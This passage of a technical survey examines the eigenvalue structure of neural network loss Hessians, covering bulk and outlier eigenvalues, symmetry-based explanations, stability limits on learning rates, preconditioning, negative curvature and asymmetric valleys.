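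Depth can also create a gap. In *Depth, Not Data*, Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed deep linear networks, which are stacks of weight matrices with no activation function between them. They made the data as balanced as possible, with inputs that vary equally in all directions and a target that treats r of those directions equally and ignores the rest. They prove that gradient descent from a suitably matched starting point leads to a Hessian with two groups of non-zero eigenvalues. In the simplest case, the r² eigenvalues in the upper group are exactly L times as large as those in the lower group, where L is the number of layers. Their simulations with two to seven layers match this.

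A chain of L single weights, all equal to 1, shows where the factor comes from. The gradient of the product has L entries of 1, so its squared length is L, which is therefore the largest eigenvalue of G. With two weights, this is the eigenvalue of 2 found above. In the full network, the upper group comes from changes to how the r target directions map to one another, which every layer can make. The lower group comes from changes that only the first or the last layer can make.

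The result shows that a gap can arise without unbalanced inputs, but it explains little of the gap in real networks. Seven layers give a factor of seven, while the largest eigenvalue measured by Chaudhari and colleagues was about 400,000 times the size of those in their bulk. The gap also still depends on the task, because the lower group disappears if the target uses every input and output direction. And Deng and colleagues set aside the zero eigenvalues, the ones an account of the bulk has to explain.

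### Too few examples for the weights

The oldest of the three accounts is a counting argument. Each output on each example contributes one gradient to G, and so at most one non-zero eigenvalue. With n examples and k outputs, G has at most nk non-zero eigenvalues, and the rest are exactly zero. The small network has one example, one output and two weights, so at least one eigenvalue of G is zero whatever the values of a and b.

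For a softmax classifier, we can count one fewer output per image, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. With Wei and Schwab's 500 images and ten classes, G therefore has at most 500 × 9 = 4,500 non-zero eigenvalues, so at least 1,720 of its 6,220 eigenvalues are zero.

Arjevani reports that Sagun and colleagues used this bound to explain part of the bulk in networks with more weights than examples. Arjevani objects that the bulk remains when the bound no longer applies, both when examples far outnumber weights and in the population loss, where the number of examples is effectively infinite. Large sets of zero eigenvalues also occur at points where R is not negligible, and a bound on G does not explain those.

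Kühn and Rosenow's main experiment supports the objection. Their network has 410,880 weights, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes. The bound therefore allows 450,000 non-zero eigenvalues. This is more than the number of weights, so the bound does not guarantee that any eigenvalue is zero, yet the network's spectrum still has a large bulk near zero.

Random matrix models do not need a shortage of data. Papyan describes one by Pennington and Bahri, who treated G and R as random matrices with known spectra and calculated the spectrum of their sum. Such models can reproduce a bulk and, with some additions, outliers. Arjevani objects that they describe very large matrices, while the same pattern occurs in tiny networks, including one with 18 weights and 12 zero eigenvalues. Arjevani also objects that they assume a random distribution from the start, so they do not show what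 in the architecture or the data determines the spectrum at a particular solution.

### Symmetries that the network almost has

In the small network, multiplying a by some number and dividing b by the same number leaves the output unchanged, which makes this change a continuous symmetry. At a = b = 1, the direction that raises a and lowers b is the one with eigenvalue zero. In general, a symmetry of the output gives G a zero eigenvalue at any setting of the weights, but gives the full Hessian one only where the gradient of the loss is zero. At a = b = 1.1, for example, G still has a zero eigenvalue, but the corresponding eigenvalue of the full Hessian is −0.21.

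Larger linear networks have many more such symmetries. If a network multiplies its input by a matrix W₁ and then by W₂, we can replace W₁ with MW₁ and W₂ with W₂M⁻¹ for any invertible matrix M without changing the output. With 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and three outputs, M has 400 entries, so 400 of the 460 weight directions are flat and 60 are not.

A ReLU between the layers breaks most of these symmetries. Kühn and Rosenow propose that it breaks them only weakly, and that the bulk comes from the formerly flat directions, which are now slightly curved. They tracked this change with the leaky ReLU, which keeps positive inputs and multiplies negative ones by 1 − ε. At ε = 0 the network is linear, and at ε = 1 it has ordinary ReLUs. They measured the Hessian of a network that copies another network perfectly, so R was zero because there were no errors.

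As ε increased, the eigenvalues that started at zero rose in proportion to ε². This is because the gradient of the linear network's output is zero along a symmetry direction, the leaky ReLU adds a gradient proportional to ε, and G contains products of two gradients. Twenty eigenvalues, one for each hidden unit, stayed at exactly zero because we can still multiply the weights into a ReLU unit by a positive factor and divide the weights out of it by the same factor without changing the output.

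The quadratic law describes how the eigenvalues leave zero, but it does not explain why they are still small at ε = 1. In this model the Hessian splits exactly into a linear part and a part from the absolute-value function:

H = (1 − ε/2)² H_linear + (ε/2)² H_absolute

At ε = 1 both factors are ¼, so the nonlinearity is no longer a small correction. The lifted eigenvalues are small there only if H_absolute is small along the old symmetry directions. Kühn and Rosenow's plots show that H_absolute is mostly small along these directions, although the gap between the two groups is small.

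Their stronger evidence comes from measuring how much of each eigenvector of the ReLU network lies within the flat directions of the linear network. A random vector would score about 0.87, because 400 of the 460 directions are flat. The eigenvectors with small eigenvalues scored close to 1, and the 60 leading eigenvectors scored close to 0, except for the outliers due to the mean gradient.

They repeated the comparison on a trained network with two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units, which reached 53% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. Before training, they rescaled the images to vary equally along the 100 directions of greatest variation and hardly at all along the rest. They then copied the trained weights into a network without ReLUs. With 100 effective inputs and nine effective outputs, this linear network should have 900 directions of high curvature.

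The ReLU network's spectrum changed at about the predicted point. Apart from nine outliers, the first 900 eigenvectors had almost no overlap with the linear network's flat directions, whereas a random vector would have an overlap of 0.998. Later eigenvectors lay almost entirely within the flat directions. Kühn and Rosenow could compute only the first 5,000 eigenvectors, but these covered 95% of the 900 directions predicted not to be flat, so the remaining 400,000 or so must lie almost entirely in the flat ones.

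The figure of 900 depends partly on how Kühn and Rosenow prepared the images. Symmetry alone leaves 3,072 × 9 = 27,648 directions that could be curved, one for each pair of an input and an effective output. Of these, 26,748 are nearly flat because the images hardly vary along those inputs. When Kühn and Rosenow kept the original variation, the sharp change between large and small eigenvalues became gradual. Symmetry thus makes about 93% of the weight directions in this network flat, and the data determine how the rest divide between large and small eigenvalues.

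### Symmetry around a nearby reference

Arjevani also attributes the bulk to broken symmetry, but looks for the symmetry in the Hessian instead of the weights. The method slightly alters the architecture or the data so that the Hessian has an exact symmetry. That symmetry makes eigenvalues repeat and often makes many of them zero. Undoing the alteration splits the repeated eigenvalues into clusters and outliers.

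One example is a three-layer ReLU network that separates two clouds of points centred at (−1, −1) and (1, 1). Swapping the two coordinates leaves the data unchanged. At the solutions Arjevani considers, the first layer uses only the sum of the coordinates, so a small change to that layer's weights has the same effect on the loss if we swap the two columns of the change. Without biases in the last layer, this and similar symmetries make the non-zero eigenvalues come in equal pairs. Ten of the 16 eigenvalues are zero, and the other six form three pairs. Restoring the two biases gives the 18-weight network, which has 12 zero eigenvalues. Two of the pairs split, and the two eigenvalues in the leading pair become the outliers.

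For k clouds with random centres, the reference case is k clouds with perpendicular centres. In that case, one large eigenvalue repeats k − 1 times, and moving the centres back to their original positions splits it into k − 1 outliers. Only 2k − 1 eigenvalues stay away from zero as k grows. With 15 classes, 15 inputs and 30 units in each hidden layer, that is 29 out of 1,800.

The first objection to weight symmetries as an explanation is that trained weights usually aren't symmetric. In the two-cloud example, two second-layer weights can take a range of unequal values without changing the function, yet the Hessian's eigenvalues still come in pairs. The second objection is that a ReLU network has too few exact symmetries to explain its zero eigenvalues. In a network with three layers and h units in each hidden layer, rescaling the units accounts for only 2h of them. Arjevani proves that if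 the network also has h inputs and one output, there are at least h(h − 1) zero eigenvalues at almost every point where the second layer's weights and biases are all positive. For h = 100, that is at least 9,900 zeros, of which rescaling could account for at most 200.

This second part is compatible with Kühn and Rosenow's account. They take their symmetries from the linear network, where the number of symmetries grows with the square of the width. The extra zeros in Arjevani's theorem have a similar origin. Where the second layer's weights and biases are positive, its ReLUs are always on and the layer acts linearly. Changes to its weights that the last layer cancels out then have no effect on the output, and Kühn and Rosenow find flat directions of this type in linear networks too. In both accounts, a large part of the bulk comes from places where a ReLU network behaves like a linear one.

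Kühn and Rosenow disagree with Arjevani about what else symmetry explains. They argue that only continuous symmetries matter, since swapping two hidden units is a discrete change and produces no flat direction. They attribute the largest outliers to the mean gradient. In Arjevani's account, swaps and the symmetries of the data are essential because they force eigenvalues to repeat, and the outliers are what remains of a repeated eigenvalue.

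The two also make different claims about eigenvalues near zero. Arjevani's h(h − 1) zeros are exact, and they disappear when the network uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, instead of ReLU. Kühn and Rosenow expect eigenvalues that are small but not zero, so the loss of exact zeros doesn't contradict their account. Lanczos measurements can't be used to choose between the two, because they don't distinguish a tiny eigenvalue from zero. Eigenvectors and repeated eigenvalues are better tests, and so far the evidence from real images is stronger for Kühn and Rosenow. Arjevani does find narrow bands of nearly equal eigenvalues in the later layers of a network trained on MNIST, but only after changing the measure of distance between weights. With ordinary distances, the bands spread out into clusters.

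## What does the skewed spectrum mean for step sizes, preconditioners and negative curvature?

The few steep directions limit the learning rate, and within that limit plain gradient descent moves very slowly along the many nearly flat ones. A preconditioner, a matrix that rescales the gradient by different amounts in different directions, can reduce this problem, but the common ones correct only part of it. Negative curvature is a separate problem because its size is a poor guide to how far to step. It is still unclear how much handling it badly harms training.

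### The limit set by the steepest direction

Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, a quadratic loss is ½λx², where x is the distance from the point of zero slope. The slope is λx, so a gradient step with learning rate η changes x to

x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

The distance shrinks only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1. For a positive λ, this means that η must be below 2/λ. With a larger η, each step lands further away on the opposite side. Plain gradient descent uses the same η in every direction, so the largest eigenvalue sets the limit:

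η < 2/λ_max

With λ_max = 40, about the value Chaudhari and colleagues measured in their network, the limit on the learning rate is 0.05. At η = 0.025, the factor 1 − ηλ is zero, so a single step reaches the minimum along the steep direction. In a nearly flat direction with curvature 0.0001, the same learning rate needs about 277,000 steps to halve the distance to the minimum. On its own, that direction would allow a learning rate of up to 20,000.

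The condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, is 400,000 here. The number of steps gradient descent needs grows in proportion to it. Podorozhny notes that with momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next, the number of steps can at best grow in proportion to the square root of the condition number. That square root is about 630 here.

The condition number is only meaningful if all the eigenvalues are positive. For the eigenvalue of −0.46 in the same network, 1 − ηλ is 1.0115 at η = 0.025, so the distance from the point of zero slope doubles about every 60 steps. This distance grows at any positive learning rate, but the loss falls as it grows.

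### Training at the limit

In practice, the largest Hessian eigenvalue, or sharpness, changes in response to the learning rate η. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks with full-batch gradient descent and found that the sharpness tended to rise until it reached 2/η, then stayed at or just above that value. The loss went up and down over short periods but kept falling over longer ones. They call this regime the edge of stability.

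Cutting the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 during a run made the sharpness immediately start rising again, until it stopped near the new limit. So measuring the sharpness and choosing a learning rate just below 2/λ_max does not keep training below the limit for long. Training with a learning rate small enough to stay below the limit throughout is possible but slow. In one experiment with cross-entropy loss, it took 3,700 steps, compared with 1,000 at a larger learning rate. For a VGG image classifier trained with extremely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6.

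Sharpness does not always rise during training. Cohen and colleagues found that it rose less in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) found that it rose only when it started below the level at which it later stabilised.

The limit also applies away from a minimum. If one step is d, the next is d − ηH̄d, where H̄ is the average Hessian between the two points. So if the curvature along d is more than 2/η, successive steps alternate in direction and grow. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the threshold by comparing consecutive steps. In the quadratic model this growth continues without end, but the third-order term described by Damian and colleagues explains why it usually doesn't.

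With SGD, the sharpness does not settle at a particular value, although Cohen and colleagues note that larger learning rates and smaller batches tend to keep it lower. Ghorbani and colleagues observed an apparent exception in a ResNet-32, where the large eigenvalues shrank after a cut in the learning rate and stayed smaller, possibly because the classifier became more confident. Cohen and colleagues found that with cross-entropy, the sharpness fell late in training because confident predictions shrink the Gauss–Newton term.

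### Why outliers slow training

A large λ_max need not make training slow. If every eigenvalue were 40, one step at η = 0.025 would solve the quadratic problem. The gap between the outliers and the other eigenvalues slows training, but only if the flatter directions contribute a substantial part of the loss. In a ResNet-32 without batch normalisation, Ghorbani and colleagues found that eigenvalues close to zero made up almost half of the eigenvalues' total size. If the weights were equally far from their best values in every direction, these flat directions would account for almost half of the remaining loss.

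Batch noise makes the problem worse. Without batch normalisation, almost 99% of the squared norm of the batch gradients lay in a few directions, which mostly coincided with the eigenvectors of the Hessian's outlier eigenvalues. The gradient was also almost perpendicular to the line from the current weights to the final ones, so most of each step did little to bring the network closer to its final weights.

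Batch normalisation keeps the outliers closer to the bulk, and the gradients were less concentrated with it. To test whether this explained the faster training, Ghorbani and colleagues compared two ResNet-32s. One computed its normalisation means and variances from each batch, as usual, and the other computed them from the whole dataset. The second network kept strong outliers and trained much more slowly, even though the largest eigenvalue was about the same in both. So the stability limit alone cannot explain the difference in speed. The test supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the change also affects the noise and the gradients.

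### Whether descent happens in the steep directions

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) interpreted the concentration of the gradient very differently in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*. They measured how much of the gradient lay in the space spanned by the k Hessian eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, where k is the number of classes. After a short period of training, the share was close to 1. The space also changed little after about 100 steps, although individual eigenvectors within it could rotate. The space spanned by the next k eigenvectors did not persist in this way.

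To first order, a gradient step changes the loss by −η times the squared length of the gradient. If almost all of that length lies in the top k directions, a step that keeps only this part should lower the loss by almost as much. Gur-Ari and colleagues make this argument on the condition that the linear approximation holds, and suggest that learning may happen in this small space.

Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested the argument. They trained small networks on images and text until the gradient lay mostly in the top k directions, then changed the updates. The training loss stopped falling when they kept only the part of each step along those steep directions, but fell as quickly as under ordinary SGD when they removed that part. The image network had reached only about 53% training accuracy at the switch, so the result was not just an effect of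 the end of training.

They use a two-weight example to explain the result:

L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²)

Suppose batch noise has pushed x to 0.01 while y is still 1. The gradient is (10, 1), so about 99% of its squared length lies along x. But x contributes only 0.05 to the loss, while y contributes 0.5. A step along x can remove at most that 0.05, and the next noisy batches will restore much of it, so lasting progress has to come from y.

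The gradient's alignment with the steep directions disappeared when training switched to full-batch gradient descent with a small learning rate, and returned when it switched back to SGD. At the edge of stability, the alignment appeared even without batch noise, because the weights oscillated across the steep directions. Steps restricted to those directions again failed to lower the loss.

For a single direction, we can calculate when a noisy step helps. If the true slope is s, the noise has variance σ² and the curvature is λ, a step lowers the expected loss only if

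η < (2/λ) · s²/(s² + σ²)

This is the stability limit multiplied by the share of the squared gradient that is not noise. Near the bottom of a steep direction, s is small, so the permitted learning rate can fall far below 2/λ. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) derives separate conditions of this kind for the steep part of a step and for the rest.

Later experiments also indicate that steps in the steep directions keep the weights near the valley floor, while steps in the other directions move them along it. In *BSFA* (2025), rescaling the steep part of each update hardly changed how quickly training converged, while rescaling the rest changed it markedly. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) removed the steep part of every update from the start of training. On a small set of CIFAR-10 images, the accuracy often matched or exceeded that of SGD, but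 many runs diverged early at larger learning rates.

Song and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why momentum and Adam work. For a small transformer, they compared the actual step with the gradient to calculate one effective learning rate for the steep directions and another for the rest. Plain gradient descent had a rate of 0.01 in both. Momentum had a rate of 0.007 in the steep directions and 0.083 in the rest, while Adam with momentum had 0.0004 and 2.66. Training was faster when the rate outside the steep directions was higher, but this correlation does not show that the higher rate was the only cause.

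### What diagonal scaling can repair

The ideal preconditioner for a quadratic loss with positive curvature is the inverse of the Hessian. It divides each component of the gradient by the curvature in that direction, so a single step reaches the minimum. Adam's running estimates of each weight's usual gradient size act as a much cheaper preconditioner. If D is the diagonal matrix of these sizes, and we ignore momentum and treat D as constant, the update is

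w → w − αD⁻¹g

Podorozhny shows that this is ordinary gradient descent after a change of units. If we measure the weights as D^(1/2)w, their Hessian becomes

H̃ = D^(−1/2) H D^(−1/2)

This is the Adam-preconditioned Hessian. The stability limit is now α < 2/λ_max(H̃), and the relevant condition number is that of H̃.

Whether the scaling helps depends on how the steep directions lie relative to the individual weights. Podorozhny compares two Hessians with the same eigenvalues, say 40 and 0.0001. In the first, each eigenvector changes only one weight, so the rows are (40, 0) and (0, 0.0001). Dividing each row by its diagonal entry makes both curvatures 1, reducing the condition number from 400,000 to 1.

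The second Hessian is the first rotated by 45 degrees, so its rows are approximately (20, 20) and (20, 20), with small differences that preserve the eigenvalue of 0.0001. The diagonal entries are equal, so dividing by them rescales both directions equally and leaves the condition number at 400,000. The loss curves sharply when both weights increase together, but is nearly flat when one increases and the other decreases. The network with output ab has this orientation at a = b = 1.

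Van der Sluis proved that dividing a matrix with only positive eigenvalues by its own diagonal gives a condition number at most m times the lowest that any diagonal scaling can achieve, where m is the largest number of non-zero entries in any row. In the rotated example m is 2, so no diagonal scaling can bring the condition number below 200,000. For a real network, m could be in the millions, so the theorem rules out very little. It also does not bound how far Adam is from the best scaling, because Adam uses gradient sizes instead of the Hessian's diagonal.

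Podorozhny reports that Adam's scaling cut the condition number by factors of 16 to 887 in networks that fit images or three-dimensional shapes. These figures are hard to interpret because the formula divides the largest eigenvalue by the absolute value of the smallest. If the smallest is negative, the ratio compares the two ends of the spectrum instead of measuring the spread of positive curvatures. For the image-fitting network FINER, 19% of the eigenvalues reportedly lie below −0.001 times the largest. That should make the ratio at most 1,000, but the reported ratio before scaling is 54,000. The two measurements may come from different points in training.

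The steep directions can also rotate during training. In *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization*, Marjankowska, Modugno and Barucca (2026) tracked the leading Hessian eigenvector in small networks trained on MNIST. Its direction gradually settled under SGD, but under Adam it kept changing until it was almost as different from its earlier direction as the eigenvector of a randomly initialised network would be. Under Adam, the eigenvector also became concentrated on the equivalent of about ten weights, while under SGD it spread over many.

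These changes have opposite implications for a preconditioner. Old curvature estimates become less useful when a direction keeps moving, but a direction confined to a few weights is closer to the unrotated example, where diagonal scaling works well. The pattern did not hold with full-batch training, and the networks were too small to show whether it holds for language models.

### Curvature between layers

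A preconditioner can handle rotated directions if it includes the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian. Storing all of them is impossible for a large network, so a common compromise is to keep one block per layer and treat the entries between layers as zero. Granziol and Juarev tested this approximation on language models. They multiplied the Hessian by a random vector covering all the layers and compared the result in each layer with what that layer's block alone would give.

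For Qwen-0.6B, which has 28 layers, the average error was 94% of the length of the correct result. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.31. For a DeepSeek coding model with 1.3 billion weights and 24 layers, the error was 121%, higher than the 100% error from returning zero for every layer, and the cosine similarity was 0.004.

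The test is severe because it adds up the influence of all the other layers. If Qwen's layers were equally large and every entry of its Hessian had the same typical size, we would expect a cosine of about 0.19. The measured cosine of 0.31 suggests that entries within a layer are somewhat larger than entries between layers, but that there are far too many entries between layers to ignore.

The DeepSeek result is harder to explain by curvature alone. The parts of a random vector in different layers are independent, so on average the other layers' contributions should neither reinforce nor cancel a layer's own. The cosine should then roughly equal the ratio of the two results' lengths, which is about 0.7 based on the reported error. Random errors in the two calculations, such as rounding, could have pushed the cosine towards zero. The Qwen figures do not have this inconsistency, so they are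 better evidence against layer-by-layer blocks.

There is also evidence for block structure on a finer scale. In *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied blocks that each correspond to the weights of one neuron or one output class. For networks with one hidden layer at random initialisation, they prove that entries between blocks of the same layer become small relative to entries within blocks as the number of classes C grows. The ratio falls in proportion to 1/C in the output layer and 1/√C in the hidden layer. In language models each possible token is a class, so C is in the tens of thousands and the effect could be strong.

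The two findings are compatible because the theorem concerns Hessian entries within a layer, while Granziol and Juarev measured the combined effect of entries between layers. Dong and colleagues saw a pattern between layers fade during cross-entropy training, but only in a small network. They suggest that block structure may help explain why optimisers such as Shampoo and Muon, which rescale the gradient of a whole weight matrix at a time, work well. An optimiser can improve on plain gradient descent even if its approximation misses much of the Hessian, so a large approximation error does not by itself show that these methods work badly.

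### How far to step along negative curvature

The most direct measurements of negative curvature come from Alain, Le Roux and Manzagol (2019), in *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks*. They trained LeNet, an image classifier with about 3.3 million weights, on MNIST with RMSProp, an optimiser that scales gradients much as Adam does. At various points in training, they computed the most positive and most negative eigenvalues with their eigenvectors. They then searched along each eigenvector v for the step size α that lowered the training loss most:

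w → w − α(g·v)v

For positive eigenvalues, the best α was close to 1/λ, as the quadratic model predicts. For negative eigenvalues, the best α had no clear relation to λ and was much larger than 1/|λ|, the value earlier work had proposed.

The network with output ab shows why there is no such rule. Start near its saddle point at a = b = 0 and move along the diagonal on which both weights rise. At distance t from the saddle, the loss is

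½(t²/2 − 1)² = ½ − ½t² + ⅛t⁴

The curvature is about −1 at both t = 0.01 and t = 0.1, so the rule gives an α of about 1 in both cases. The minimum is at t = √2, and reaching it in one step takes an α of about 140 from the first point and 13 from the second. The fourth-order term determines where the minimum is, but it has almost no effect on the Hessian near the saddle.

Alain and colleagues found the same weakness when they compared the true loss with the quadratic model. The model was still acceptable at α = 1 along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, but along the one with the most negative eigenvalue it failed once α was more than about 0.05 in either direction. RMSProp's steps were much smaller than the scale at which the model failed, so the model described the loss over those steps but could not be used to choose longer ones.

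Directions of negative curvature were also less stable over time. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalue at steps 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 remained steep throughout training, but the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue at step 2,500 had positive curvature at many other times. An optimiser that builds up its estimate of the Hessian over many steps could therefore track the steep directions but would often be wrong about the negative ones.

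Even so, the best step along a direction of negative curvature typically lowered the loss by more than the best step along a direction of positive curvature. The total gain was larger along positive directions because there were far more of them. The gains available along positive directions shrank during training, while those along negative directions stayed about the same. Alain and colleagues take this as a sign that current optimisers exploit negative curvature poorly.

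The result is suggestive, but it comes from one network and one dataset. The calculations also left out more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues, those closest to zero. The gains from separate searches cannot simply be added, because a long step in one direction changes the loss along the others. Alain and colleagues propose keeping a running estimate of the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue and sometimes stepping along it. They did not test this, and the estimate would have to track a direction that changes quickly.

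### Newton's method and the sign of curvature

Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse Hessian, which divides the gradient's component along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue. A negative eigenvalue reverses the step along its eigenvector and moves the weights uphill, towards the point of zero slope. Saddle-free Newton divides by the absolute value instead, so the step goes downhill. Gauss–Newton uses only the Gauss–Newton term of the Hessian, so it does not reverse the step either.

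On the diagonal above, starting at t = 0.1 with a loss of 0.495, one full step of each method gives:

| Method | Curvature it divides by | New t | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton | −0.985 | −0.001 | 0.500 |
| Saddle-free Newton | 0.985 | 0.201 | 0.480 |
| Gauss–Newton | 0.01 | 10.05 | about 1,225 |

Newton's method lands almost on the saddle. Saddle-free Newton moves the right way but covers only a small part of the distance to the minimum at √2. Gauss–Newton also moves the right way, but the Gauss–Newton term is tiny near this saddle, so the step goes far past the minimum. Adding a positive constant to the curvature, known as damping, shortens such steps. Choosing the right direction therefore does not solve the step-length problem that Alain and colleagues found.

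*Nonlinear Discretizations and Newton's Method* (Rowan, 2025) shows that attraction to saddles can make training fail. Rowan trained a network with 140 weights to fit a sine wave, using the exact Hessian with slight damping and shortened steps. In nine out of ten runs, the network converged to an output of zero everywhere. Most of the Hessian's eigenvalues there were close to zero, and the rest were about evenly split between positive and negative, so this was a saddle point. Networks with sine activations failed in the same way in four out of five runs. Adam fitted the same wave without difficulty.

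Rowan argues that approximate Newton methods succeed because they do not reproduce the true Hessian. BFGS, for example, estimates curvature from successive gradients and keeps all the eigenvalues of its estimate positive. On a simple two-parameter problem, BFGS and saddle-free Newton reached a minimum from every starting point tried, while exact Newton often stopped at saddles or maxima.

### Whether saddles stall Adam

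Adam never divides by a negative number, so saddles do not attract it as they attract Newton's method. It could still slow down near a saddle, where the gradient is small. Podorozhny argues that this happens when FINER fits a single image, comparing Adam with a cubic-regularised method, which adds a third-degree penalty to the quadratic model so that it can take a finite downhill step along negative curvature.

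Podorozhny measures the quality of the fit in decibels, where an increase of ten decibels indicates a mean squared error ten times smaller. Adam reached 67.7 decibels after about 100,000 steps and seven minutes, and 78.2 after a million steps and 70 minutes. The cubic-regularised method reached 125.5 decibels in two hours and 133.5 in a longer run of 4.8 hours. Its final error was more than 300,000 times smaller than Adam's, although it also ran for longer.

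It is less certain that a saddle caused the gap. Podorozhny reports that Adam's updates vanished while the Hessian still had negative eigenvalues. But Adam's error fell by a factor of about eleven between 100,000 and a million steps, so Adam had not stopped at 100,000 steps. Slow movement along a nearly flat direction would also produce small updates.

Results from other networks in the same study weaken the link further. In one that fits a three-dimensional shape, 67% of the eigenvalues were below the negative cut-off, yet Adam did about as well as the second-order methods. In a smaller network the share was 92%, and Adam reached the limit of numerical precision. L-BFGS, a version of BFGS that needs less memory, kept its curvature estimate positive but still stalled at 7.3 decibels on the FINER image.

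The image-fitting runs use the full loss at every step, so there is no batch noise to push the weights away from a saddle. They also continue far past roughly 50 decibels, where Podorozhny says the errors become invisible. A classifier or language model trained on small batches and judged on new data may gain little from the same treatment of negative curvature. If Wei and Schwab are right that batch noise produces some of the negative eigenvalues, lowering the learning rate would remove those without any special step.

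## What is an asymmetric valley, and how common are they?

An asymmetric valley is a minimum where, along at least one line through it, the loss rises much faster on one side than on the other. Haowei He and colleagues found such a line for every image classifier they trained. But they searched a narrow set of directions, and most random directions through the same points were about equally steep on both sides. Nobody appears to have published such a measurement for a language model.

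### The definition

Start at w, the point where training ended, choose a direction u of length 1, and move a distance l from w, either forwards or backwards. He and colleagues call u an asymmetric direction if, at every distance l between ζ and r,

slope of L(w + lu) < p  and  slope of L(w − lu) > cp

Each slope is the rate at which the training loss L rises as l grows. The definition has four constants:

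- r is the range, the largest distance at which the condition has to hold.
- p is an upper bound on the slope on the flat side.
- c is the ratio and must be greater than 1. The slope on the sharp side has to exceed c times p.
- ζ (zeta) is the size of the excluded zone around w, where the condition does not apply.

A minimum is an asymmetric valley if at least one direction through it is asymmetric.

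The simplest example is a valley with two straight walls. Suppose the loss rises by 0.2 per unit to the right of the bottom and by 1 per unit to the left. If we set p just above 0.2, c can be almost 5. The bottom is a corner, so the excluded zone can be as small as we like.

Near the rounded bottom of a smooth valley, both slopes are nearly zero, so the sharp side cannot be steeper than cp. The excluded zone covers this part of the curve.

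The small network with output ab also meets the definition. Starting from a = b = 1, the loss rises at a rate of 2t(1 + t)(2 + t) if we add t to both weights, and 2t(1 − t)(2 − t) if we subtract t from both. For t between 0.5 and 1, the first rate is above 3.75 and the second is below 0.75, so c is 5. For t between 0.9 and 1, c is about 50. It is larger on the same curve because the narrower range lies next to the saddle point at a = b = 0, where the slope falls to zero. A value of c therefore means little without r and ζ.

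The definition also has a loophole, because it sets only an upper limit on the flat side's slope and so allows the loss to fall there. The symmetrical parabola x², again measured off-centre from x = 0.2, therefore counts as asymmetric with r = 0.3, p = 0.2, c = 3 and ζ = 0.1.

### The search in image classifiers

He et al. trained 30 image classifiers, with five runs each of ResNet-110, ResNet-164 and DenseNet-100 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They then drew random directions with entries between 0 and 1, and for every network they found an asymmetric direction with c above 2.

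They report the constants of one direction for each combination. The last column is the product cp, the slope that the sharp side exceeds.

| Network | Dataset | r | ζ | p | c | cp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| ResNet-164 | CIFAR-10 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.027 | 12.1 | 0.33 |
| DenseNet-100 | CIFAR-10 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 0.00022 | 452.5 | 0.10 |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-100 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 0.032 | 5.52 | 0.18 |
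| ResNet-164 | CIFAR-100 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 0.0175 | 7.66 | 0.13 |
| DenseNet-100 | CIFAR-100 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.0198 | 2.259 | 0.045 |

With these numbers, the loss of ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 rises by less than 0.26 on the flat side and by more than 1.95 on the sharp side between distances 1.2 and 2.5. The network has about 1.7 million weights, so moving 2.5 along such a direction changes each weight by less than 0.002 on average.

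An off-centre parabola is unlikely to explain this result. To produce the same constants, its lowest point would have to lie about 2.1 units away on the flat side, so the loss would fall over most of the measured range. But He et al. describe the loss on that side as growing slowly.

The ratio for DenseNet-100 is as high as 452.5 because the flat-side slope is only 0.00022. The sharp side is one-fifteenth as steep as that of ResNet-110 on the same images. Adding 0.001 to the flat-side slope would reduce the ratio to about 82. The difference between the two slopes, about 0.1, describes this valley better than their ratio.

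The choice of range matters for real networks too. In the conference version, He and colleagues give a ratio of 15 for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, twice the earlier figure. For that ratio, the range runs from 0.6 to 2.0, p is 0.03, and the guaranteed slope on the sharp side is 0.45 instead of 1.5. They also search two more networks, ResNet-56 and VGG-16, and two more image datasets, SVHN and STL-10, with the same outcome.

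### Whether the shape persists nearby

Asymmetry would matter little for training if it existed only along one exact line, so He and colleagues tested whether one asymmetric direction of a trained ResNet-110 stayed asymmetric at nearby points. They moved the weights to 100 random points up to a distance of 25 away, without moving along the direction itself. The direction was still asymmetric at every point, with r = 4, p = 0.1, c = 5.22 and ζ = 2, and the 100 curves were very similar.

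The neighbours may have been too far away to show what the bottom of the valley looks like. The loss axis in the published plot is marked from 1.6 to 2.2, and a network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.3. These points therefore seem to lie well outside the low-loss region where training ended, although the lopsided shape evidently extends a long way.

He and colleagues also followed one asymmetric direction through the 200 epochs of a training run. At several epochs, they plotted the loss along this direction, up to 15 units either side of the current weights. The profile changed during the first 40 epochs and was relatively stable afterwards. This is better evidence that SGD encounters the asymmetry, because the curves pass through points that training visited. However, it covers only one direction, which was chosen because it was asymmetric at the end of training.

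### What "every minimum" means

The claim that all the minima were asymmetric valleys is weaker than it sounds, because a minimum w qualifies if the loss is asymmetric enough along just one direction through it, and a network has a vast number of directions. Perfect symmetry would require the loss at w + d to equal the loss at w − d for every possible change d.

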